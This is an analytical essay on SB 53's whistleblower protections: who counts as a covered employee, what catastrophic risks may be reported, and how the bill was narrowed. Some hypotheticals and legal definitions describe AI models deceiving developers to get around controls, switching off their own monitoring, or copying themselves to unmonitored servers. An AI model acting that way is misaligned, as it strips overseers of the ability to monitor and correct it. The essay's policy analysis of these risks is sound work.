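# Whistleblower protection in California's SB 53: the limits to "covered employees" and catastrophic risk

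## Why SB 53 has whistleblower rules, and what the law protected before

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) regulates the companies that build the most powerful AI models. It forbids them from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's work endangers the public, even if the company has broken no law. The scope of this protection is disputed because it covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents, and only dangers on the scale of a catastrophe.

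Critics think these limits are too tight. Luskin (2025), writing in Tech Policy Press, welcomed the act as a step forward, partly because companies must post employees' rights in the workplace, but judged that it fell short on whistleblower protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the protections "only partial success", but it also defends the limit on which employees are covered, because employees whose job is to handle these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025. It has applied since 1 January 2026 (CEB, *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA*, 2026).

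### Section 1102.5 and its two gaps

California already had a general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, an employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise retaliate against an employee for reporting what the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The employee does not have to prove that the violation happened. The report can go to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The protection applies whether or not reporting violations is part of the employee's job.

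The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation, employees whom the employer suspects of having reported something, and relatives of a whistleblower. According to *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, an employer that retaliates may have to give the employee the job back and pay lost wages. The employer is also liable for a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee.

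This law has two gaps for AI companies, one of which concerns contractors. The Labor Commissioner's notice states that "employees are the protected class", but the Institute for Law & AI points out that AI companies often give contractors safety work such as red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails. Some agency staff may still have a claim against the company where they work, because Section 1102.5 also covers a "client employer", roughly a business that gets its workers from a labor contractor. The Institute for Law & AI also thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they should be treated as an employee. That argument would be much harder for an independent expert who tests a model for three weeks.

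The other gap is that section 1102.5 protects reports of violations, so it doesn't cover someone who reports a danger to the public that breaks no law. The notice does list unsafe working conditions among the protected subjects, but only as they affect the safety of employees. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, explained why this gap matters more in AI than in most industries. A safety hazard in an established industry probably violates some existing law or regulation, they wrote, so the general whistleblower law covers a report of it. They called AI "a nearly unregulated industry", where an employee could find something dangerous that violates no rule.

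Other laws did little to fill the gap. *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* (Broad-Cavanagh, 2024), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reviews the alternatives. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report several kinds of fraud and breaches of securities rules. It did not cover employees of OpenAI, a private company, and it does not cover most safety concerns at any company. California courts also recognize a claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, but that claim too will often require that the employer's conduct broke a statute.

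Another weakness of Section 1102.5, which has drawn less comment, is that it does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches trade secret confidentiality. AI companies keep much of their technical work secret, so a company could try to use this exception against an employee who gives internal test results to a regulator. It is hard to predict how far a court would allow this.

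### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In practice, the first obstacle for many AI employees was their own contract. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. According to the report, as quoted by Willison (2024), the agreement forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which Piper said was probably worth millions of dollars. Within a week, OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and told them that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

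In July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers from speaking about risks, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported. US Senator Grassley (2024) then asked the company in a letter whether it had actually removed the restrictive language from its agreements, and requested copies.

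Between these events, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind; six stayed anonymous. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The letter identified the second gap, that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

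The signatories asked the companies, not a legislature, to end agreements that bar risk-related criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for a culture that lets staff speak openly about risks, and for a promise not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. The demands included former employees, did not distinguish safety staff from other staff, and set no minimum level of harm. SB 53 is narrower on each of these points, and it does not expressly protect going to the public.

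Section 1102.5 forbids a "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops an employee from reporting. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of the new act, also includes "contract" in its matching list. A separate clause bars AI developers from entering into a contract that prevents a disclosure protected by Section 1102.5. Both provisions apply only to "covered employees".

### SB 1047 and its veto

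California first attempted a law in the same year, with State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, build in a way to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. Its whistleblower clause addressed both gaps in Section 1102.5. As Broad-Cavanagh describes it, the clause barred developers from retaliating against an employee who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, on reasonable belief, either that the developer was breaking the bill's requirements or that its model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". An employee reporting such a risk did not need to allege a violation. The clause also protected contractors and subcontractors, and developers would have had to give all of these workers an anonymous internal reporting channel. On 9 September 2024, more than a hundred current and former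 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, wrote to Newsom in support of the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The objections that legislative committees later quoted from his veto message concerned the whole regulatory scheme. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. None of these objections concerned the whistleblower clause, which helps explain why Wiener could revive the idea a few months later with so little resistance.

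### What the governor's working group recommended

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group released a draft report in March 2025. Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, praised the group for addressing whistleblower protections, which they called "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions". The group published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June.

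Its whistleblower section is short, and more cautious than later accounts of it suggest. The group observed that most existing laws apply to all employees of an organization, and said the "central question" was whether to protect other people too, such as contractors. It noted that wider coverage may make companies more accountable but costs more, because developers may need extra reporting channels and legal frameworks. The group did not decide between the two options, and the section does not propose protecting only some employees.

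The group went a little further on which topics whistleblower protections might cover. It noted that existing protections in many sectors center on violations of law. But a company might release a model without following the steps in its own safety policy, which could clearly create a risk and breach the policy without violating any law. The group concluded that "policymakers may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities", perhaps modelled on the "good faith" reporting of risks in cybersecurity. It did not suggest a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. It deliberately left aside enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, though it called both essential to the design of a whistleblower policy.

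The AI Whistleblower Initiative, in *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, praised the group for calling for protection beyond strict legal violations, though the group's wording, "may consider", is weaker than a call. The Initiative made a stronger point in criticizing the passage on contractors. It argued that the supposed extra cost is small because most of the AI companies already comply with European rules that require reporting channels open to outsiders, and some, including Meta and OpenAI, already run public ones.

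### From a whistleblower bill to a transparency act

By the time the working group finished, SB 53 was halfway through the legislature. Wiener had introduced it on 7 January 2025, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard on 8 April set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. Separately, it protected whistleblowers at companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing. Any employee of such a company could report a "critical risk", or false or misleading statements about how the company managed one. This early version therefore protected reports of dangers that broke no law, which existing law did not, but it left out contractors. The committee had received no opposition, and the Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May.

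Senator Scott Wiener's press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced amendments that drew on the working group's report and would require the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. The bill kept its whistleblower protections and extended them to contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of the expanded bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups as opposed unless amended.

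Legislators amended SB 53 on 2 and 5 September. The September analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns". The amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million a year to $500 million. They also narrowed the group of people with whistleblower protection and lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill. The Assembly passed it on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

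### What counts as a violation of SB 53

The transparency duties matter to whistleblowers because Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and breaching one of these duties is now a violation. The duties apply to a "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

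Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless they were made in good faith and reasonable at the time.

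A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must include summaries of its risk assessments in its transparency reports, and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally. It may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident doesn't face this penalty, but it has still broken a state statute, and its employees can report that violation.

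These rules change the outcome in the working group's example. A large frontier developer that releases a model without following its published framework now breaks the law, and Section 1102.5 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to report it, whatever their job. The enacted text expressly preserves that right for employees who are not "covered". The Institute for Law & AI considers this a real gain, because employees can for the first time tell the authorities that a company's public account of its safety work is wrong.

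But the company writes the framework itself, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the act sets no particular standard for what the framework must contain. A vague framework is hard to violate, and a developer can follow a precise one and still build something dangerous. An employee who sees that happen has no violation to report, so Section 1102.5 doesn't protect them. Their protection then depends on whether they and the danger both fit the definitions in SB 53's own whistleblower provisions.

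## Who is protected: the "covered employee" limit

If an AI company employee reports a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects them only if they are a "covered employee". Section 1107 of the Labor Code (on FindLaw) defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Legislators added the definition on 5 September 2025, eight days before the bill's final vote. Earlier versions protected employees in any job, and some people who were not employees.

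### How "employee" became "covered employee"

The bill used the phrase about risk before it defined "covered employee". In the text of 27 March 2025, on LegiPlex, "employee" meant anyone who worked for the company for a wage or salary. It also included corporate officers, and contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm". The phrase limited only the contractors, subcontractors and advisers, so an accountant on the payroll could have reported a danger without working on risk, but a contractor could not.

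Contractors therefore had some protection earlier than summaries of the bill suggest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's description of the March version mentioned only employees, and Wiener's July press release presented contractors as an addition. The March wording was clumsy, though. It defined a contractor as a firm and its responsible managers, which left it unclear whether freelancers were covered. It also used "critical harm" and "covered models", terms left over from SB 1047 that the new bill did not define.

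In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as protecting "employees and contractors of large developers". The Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September version repeats those words. In the floor analysis of the 5 September version, the same sentence mentions only employees.

The September amendment removed contractors and applied the phrase that had limited outsiders in March to the company's own staff. It also replaced "involved with" with "responsible for", which is stricter, since an engineer can easily be involved in risk work without being responsible for it.

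Legislators could have missed that the amended bill protects only risk staff. In its analysis of 11 September, the privacy committee listed the removal of contractors among the recent amendments and noted that "red-teamers or auditors" would have no protection. It gave the new definition of a covered employee but did not list the restriction to risk staff as a change. The floor analysis of the amended bill still describes the protection as covering "an employee". The privacy committee left the merits of the whistleblower provisions to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which had approved the bill on 1 July. The bill history on LegiScan shows no later hearing in that committee.

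The privacy committee heard the amended bill on 11 September. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said that someone working at an AI lab who sees a danger to public safety should be able to speak without fear of retribution. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she believed the protection had been in the bill from the start. Neither mentioned the new limit. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) still described the bill as protecting "workers and contractors".

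### What is known about the negotiations

At the hearing, Wiener said his team had worked on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, also described negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, and said they addressed "good faith concerns about large developers". Neither explained why the whistleblower provisions had changed.

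Another Encode official, Sunny Gandhi, gave a fuller explanation to the San Francisco Public Press. Gandhi said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm from shielding insiders who might reveal proprietary information. If too many people had these protections, Gandhi argued, the number who might use them unfairly against the companies "goes really high". Encode wanted to protect the public, but also took seriously the companies' wish to keep their trade secrets and not be "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers". This explains why a sponsor accepted a narrower group, but doesn't establish who proposed the wording.

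The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out, but Wiener said he could not recall details from the end of the session, and a spokesperson declined to name the people and organizations involved. Wiener's staff did acknowledge discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption.

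The main trade groups still objected to the bill after it was amended. In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly committee's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that California's whistleblower law was already robust and that a special standard for one industry would cause confusion. In the quoted passages, they opposed having separate rules at all and did not ask that protection be limited to risk staff.

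### What covered and other employees may report

Under section 1107.1 (as published on FindLaw), a covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. In either case, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

Employees who are not covered have no protection under SB 53 for reporting a danger, but they keep their rights under Section 1102.5. Luskin finds the clause that preserves these rights unclear. It is fairly plain about violations, though, because it expressly mentions these employees' right to report violations of SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI reads it this way, as do Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. Any employee of a frontier developer may therefore report a breach of the transparency duties, such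 as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, a late incident report, or a large developer's failure to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its safety framework.

This helps more employees than the narrow definition might suggest. An engineer who knows of a dangerous test result and believes the company's public risk summary conceals it can report the summary as misleading.

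The incident rule, by contrast, tends to help late, because a company usually has to report an incident only after it has caused harm, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The company must report this even if nobody has been hurt, provided the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the company doesn't, any employee can report that.

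### What covered status adds

A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights under SB 53. A large frontier developer must also give them an anonymous way to report dangers and violations inside the company. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

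The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if their identity comes out. The Institute also warns that a company could probably work out who sent a report, especially if it opens the channel only to covered employees. A narrow reading of "covered employee" would make this easier, because only a few people could have sent the report.

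A covered employee can also report to a supervisor, to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, to the Attorney General, or to a "federal authority". Both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The wording leaves a smaller gap inside the company, where a lawyer who investigates complaints but is neither the employee's supervisor nor a covered employee does not clearly qualify as a recipient.

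An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. The employee can ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from asserting their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may recover legal fees.

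According to the Institute for Law & AI, any employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a violation can already seek court orders and have the burden of proof shifted to the employer. Covered employees also have these remedies when they report dangers that don't involve a violation.

The law is less clear about what money an employee could recover. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not spell out back pay, restored benefits, or compensatory and punitive damages. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a successful whistleblower would receive damages, but calls the Labor Code's fine of up to $10,000 "meagre" compared with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. Section 1107.1 lets employees combine its remedies with those in other laws, but this may not help someone who reported only a danger much, since Section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation.

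### Applying the definition

Whether someone is covered depends on the four events that count as critical safety incidents. They are:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changing or stealing them, with resulting death, injury or property loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
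- the kind of deception by a model described above.

A covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident, so an incident does not have to have occurred. The San Francisco Public Press reported that for three of the four types of incident, the law protects whistleblowers only after injury or death, but section 1107.1 does not limit employees to reporting those four types.

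The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad and a narrow reading of "covered employee." The broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff, including anyone with some responsibility for information security. The narrow reading covers only the safety team, or even just the members who handle catastrophic risks. The Institute thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but says a court may have to decide.

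A safety researcher who tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is covered on either reading. Coverage is less certain for a colleague on the same team who studies political bias, because that work has little to do with any of the four incidents.

A security engineer who protects model weights also has a good case for being covered, because theft of weights is on the list. The whistleblower definition includes property loss, whereas, according to the Assembly committee's September analysis, the matching definition for companies' incident reports includes only death or bodily injury. This makes it easier for security staff to argue that their work qualifies, although the narrowest reading would still exclude them.

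Suppose a product engineer working on a coding assistant notices in the logs that the model has been switching off its own monitoring. This engineer is probably not covered, unless the job includes something like running safety checks before a release. If there is no violation to report, SB 53 does not stop the company from punishing the engineer for telling the Attorney General, or even their own manager. The engineer could tell a covered colleague, who could then make a protected report, but SB 53 would not protect the engineer's part in it. Luskin suggests that a common-law claim for wrongful discharge might help such employees.

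A contract red-teamer may run the same tests as the safety researcher, but is not an employee. Ganz and Koch think that a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers certain contractors. Legislators deliberately removed contractors during drafting, which counts against reading "employee" to include contractors in general. A contractor would do better to argue that the working relationship is really employment, because that argument does not depend on the drafting history. Neither argument looks promising for an outside evaluation firm, and Ganz and Koch warn that a non-disclosure agreement can bar the firm from taking its concerns to a regulator.

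A board member who is not also an employee has no protection either, even if they oversee the company's safety work. The San Francisco Public Press lists board members among the people protected in early drafts, but the March text names only corporate officers. At a large developer, directors must receive the internal reports every quarter, so a director could learn of a danger from them and have no protection under SB 53 for telling the Attorney General.

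### Arguments over the limit

Luskin argues that potential whistleblowers need comprehensive ways to report "no matter their role or responsibilities". The main reply, from the Institute for Law & AI, is that people whose job is to handle these risks will make better-informed reports. The quality of reports matters because the state has little expertise. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier AI company employees in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns. An office with few specialists might handle a small number of expert reports better than many reports of mixed quality.

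But an employee of any rank already needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, which should exclude most poorly founded claims. The bill's sponsors also told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in April that "AI researchers and engineers will likely be the first to know" of a danger. They did not limit this to risk staff. The argument from expertise also does not justify excluding contract red-teamers, who may know as much about a model's dangers as any employee. Ganz and Koch consider outside evaluation organizations the best placed to oversee models because they do not share insiders' conflicting incentives.

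The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents technology whistleblowers, had supported an early draft. Its program director, Margaux Ewen, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrowing was "concerning" and that the broadest possible scope is always the most protective. Gandhi's point about trade secrets and unfair use directly addresses this objection. A company has a real interest in keeping its training methods secret, and an employee who expects to be fired could file a weak report to gain leverage.

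SB 53 already limits the first of these problems. It protects reports to officials and certain people inside the company, but does not expressly protect reports to the press. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, whistleblower reports to the Attorney General are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before sharing the reports. As for unfair use, any employee can already try to gain leverage by alleging a violation under Section 1102.5.

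There may also be fewer potential whistleblowers than Gandhi feared. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, written about the early draft, estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people might be able to make such reports. The companies' concern is more persuasive for contractors, who, according to the San Francisco Public Press, often outnumber employees in the AI industry. But legislators could have limited contractor protection to those who work on risk, as the March draft did.

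Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had also backed an early draft, wanted protections that were "fairly broad and fairly standard". Its advocacy director, Tracy Rosenberg, complained to the same outlet that the final version covers "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". She is right about reports of dangers, but she overlooks every employee's right to report violations of SB 53, which means staff outside the safety team can report more than they could before.

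Luskin's objection about litigation is harder to answer, because an employee has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled on the definition. Someone who wrongly assumes they are covered could lose their job without a remedy. A company could reduce this uncertainty by telling employees which of them it regards as covered, or by promising not to retaliate against anyone who reports a danger. SB 53 requires neither. The company can meet its duty by posting a general notice of covered employees' rights in the workplace and giving the same notice to new and remote staff.

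## What may be reported: the catastrophic-risk limit

Section 1107.1 limits which dangers covered employees can report if those dangers break no law. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", and the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" in detail but does not define the other terms.

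### The enacted test

Section 1107, as it appears on FindLaw, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster to which a frontier developer materially contributes by developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

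- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Serious injuries count as well as deaths, though summaries often omit them. The synopsis in the Assembly privacy committee's September analysis, for example, mentions only "more than 50 deaths". The omission matters because many disasters injure more people than they kill. The natural reading adds deaths and serious injuries together, so a chemical release expected to kill 10 people and seriously injure 45 is large enough. The Institute for Law & AI objects that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report. That is correct if nobody else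 is hurt, but two serious injuries would bring the total above 50.

The definition excludes risk from three sources. The first is information that a model outputs, if the public can already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

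The federal exclusion has drawn the most criticism. Luskin points out that the government's nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed and injured people. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the Department of Defense had announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two months before legislators added the exclusion. An employee could argue that a company's careless work on a military model is the company's own activity, not the government's. But SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, so employees on military projects have the least certain protection.

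Under a separate rule, section 1107.2, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. The rule appears in both the transparency and whistleblower parts of SB 53 as enacted, so it applies here. If a model stole $200 million from a bank and the bank's shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $200 million would count. The whistleblower part mentions property loss only in its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the rule concerns the size of the disaster. It does not limit what whistleblowers can recover in court, although the San Francisco Public Press interpreted it that way.

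The words "public health or safety" could also leave reports about property loss unprotected. Suppose a model could steal $2 billion from bank accounts without human direction. That risk meets the act's definition of catastrophic risk, but the company could argue that a loss of money does not endanger anyone's health or safety. The employee could reply that this reading would make much of the $1 billion test pointless, and that courts must interpret the act liberally. The bill's July wording avoided this problem by protecting any report that the company's activities "pose a catastrophic risk".

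The whistleblower provisions cover more models than the rest of the act. The transparency duties concern frontier models, but the Labor Code definitions refer to foundation models, which can be any size. According to CalMatters' transcript, Wiener told the September hearing that whistleblower protections "do apply to smaller models as well". But the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only a company's frontier models, so an employee worried about a smaller model may have no violation to report under Section 1102.5 and would then have to rely on the protection for reporting dangers.

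The company must still be a frontier developer, and the model must be general-purpose, so a model trained only on genetic data would probably not qualify. The AI Whistleblower Initiative had asked legislators to include specialized biology models, which can be dangerous without being general.

### How the definition changed

The bill originally used the term "critical risk". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, the damage threshold was already $1 billion, but the number of people killed or seriously injured had to exceed 100. By July the term was "catastrophic risk". The Assembly privacy committee's July analysis included an amendment lowering the number of people to 50, and LegiScan's bill history shows that the Assembly amended the bill the day after the hearing, so the lower number dates from July rather than from the September cuts.

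| | March version | 8 July version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Separate events | No single-incident condition in the committee's summary | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident only |
| Weapons | Creation and release of a weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Same as July |
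| Cyberattacks | Any cyberattack | Conducting or assisting in one | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by a model | With limited human intervention, any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | With limited human intervention, extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | With no meaningful human oversight, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Exclusions | None listed | None listed | Public information, lawful federal activity, no material contribution, share value |

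Halving the threshold number of people made more dangers reportable, but most later changes made fewer reportable. Several of these changes match requests from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, whose letter is quoted in the July analysis. The groups wrote that the words "scheme, or course of conduct" were "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". They objected to including models that assist in a cyberattack, since existing software can do that too. They also suggested leaving out federal operations, publicly available data and non-material contributions. The enacted law follows the letter on all of these points, though it keeps extortion and theft by false pretense, which the groups also wanted to exclude. No other published document matches the changes so closely, but this doesn't prove that the letter caused them.

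The governor's working group had advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. In its September analysis, the privacy committee justified the list of model conduct on this basis, saying that each item would once have required expert knowledge. A search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one.

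This reasoning supports the weapons category and the exclusion for public information, but it is less convincing for cyberattacks. The committee's example includes a model writing the code for a virus, which helps a human attacker as much as it helps a model acting alone. The enacted definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts alone.

### Five sample reports

The following examples all assume that the employee is covered and that the company has broken no law.

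If an employee finds that a model, acting without supervision, could disable hospital equipment and seriously harm at most 40 patients, SB 53 does not protect a report of that risk. But the law covers a material risk of harming more than 50 people even if that is not the most likely outcome. An employee whose best estimate is 40 could therefore still qualify if the evidence shows a real chance of 60, for instance because several hospitals share the same system and one attack could disable them all.

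**A large cyberattack directed by a human.** A criminal group could use the company's model to shut down a regional power grid, choosing the targets and approving each step. Hundreds of people might die, but an employee who reported this risk would probably have no protection, because humans would be overseeing the attack and the model would not be escaping anyone's control. The Institute for Law & AI says that such attacks fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk however large they are. The July version of the bill would have included this one, because it covered models that "assist in a cyberattack". At the September hearing, Wiener cited models that could help someone shut down banks or the power grid as an example of what worried people, although the bill no longer covered most such cases. The employee would have a better argument if the attackers only picked a target and left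 the model to work unsupervised for several days, because a court might decide that this was not "meaningful" oversight.

An employee might see evidence that a chatbot has encouraged suicidal users to kill themselves in dozens of unconnected conversations, and that more than 50 people may die over a year. These deaths would probably not arise from a single incident, as the law requires. The Institute for Law & AI gives a similar example, in which one model threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. The employee would also have to show that the chatbot's conduct amounted to one of the listed crimes, and encouraging suicide is not clearly murder or assault. Wiener told the hearing that cases of models urging children to kill themselves "may or may not fall into the definitions". Under the enacted wording, they almost certainly do not. The July version's "course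 of conduct" wording would at least have removed the single-incident obstacle.

**Expert-level help with a biological weapon.** Suppose tests show that a model can guide a user with little training through making a dangerous pathogen, and the company plans to release it without effective safeguards. An employee's report of this risk fits the definition best. It qualifies even though a human would direct the work, because the requirement that the model act without meaningful human oversight applies only to cyberattacks and the listed crimes.

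The company's most likely defense is that the information is already public. The committee's September analysis describes an MIT classroom exercise that illustrates how this dispute might arise. Within an hour, students using chatbots identified four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The chatbots also produced detailed laboratory protocols and helped the students find DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The pathogens' names may well be in any textbook, but a complete plan adapted to the user's questions is harder to find elsewhere. An employee should therefore report what the model adds to public sources, not only that it discusses dangerous subjects.

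**A model evading its developer's control.** A model in internal use might copy itself to a server that the company does not monitor. The definition of catastrophic risk includes evading control even if the model commits no crime, and it covers a developer's own use of a model as well as its release. But the employee must also connect the escape to a disaster of the required size. A model with access to the company's code and the ability to attack other systems might pose such a risk, whereas a weak model might not. In a letter quoted in the Assembly floor analysis, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk and feared that companies could face investigation for what a model might do rather than what it had done. The size requirement addresses part of this concern, since an escape with no plausible route to mass harm is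 not a catastrophic risk.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative raised another case that the list still does not cover. A model that mismanages an electricity grid by mistake could cause more than $1 billion in damage without attacking anything, committing a crime or escaping control. The Initiative proposed a catch-all category for any danger above the damage threshold, but legislators did not add one.

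### Harm does not have to have happened

The San Francisco Public Press reported that employees are protected only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, unless they predict a catastrophe. A table in the same article goes further, showing no protection under SB 53 before harm occurs. Both statements rest on the definition of a critical safety incident, but that definition determines who is covered rather than what they may report.

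The reporting clause is about future harm, since it protects a report that the company's activities "pose" a danger, and a catastrophic risk is a risk that something "will" happen. When the newspaper asked Wiener in November whether employees could report a danger before any harm occurred, he replied, "I think it would be before or after." He was right about "before", provided that the danger is catastrophic. A report made afterwards may be harder to fit under this clause if the danger has passed, though the employee could still report the company for failing to disclose the incident.

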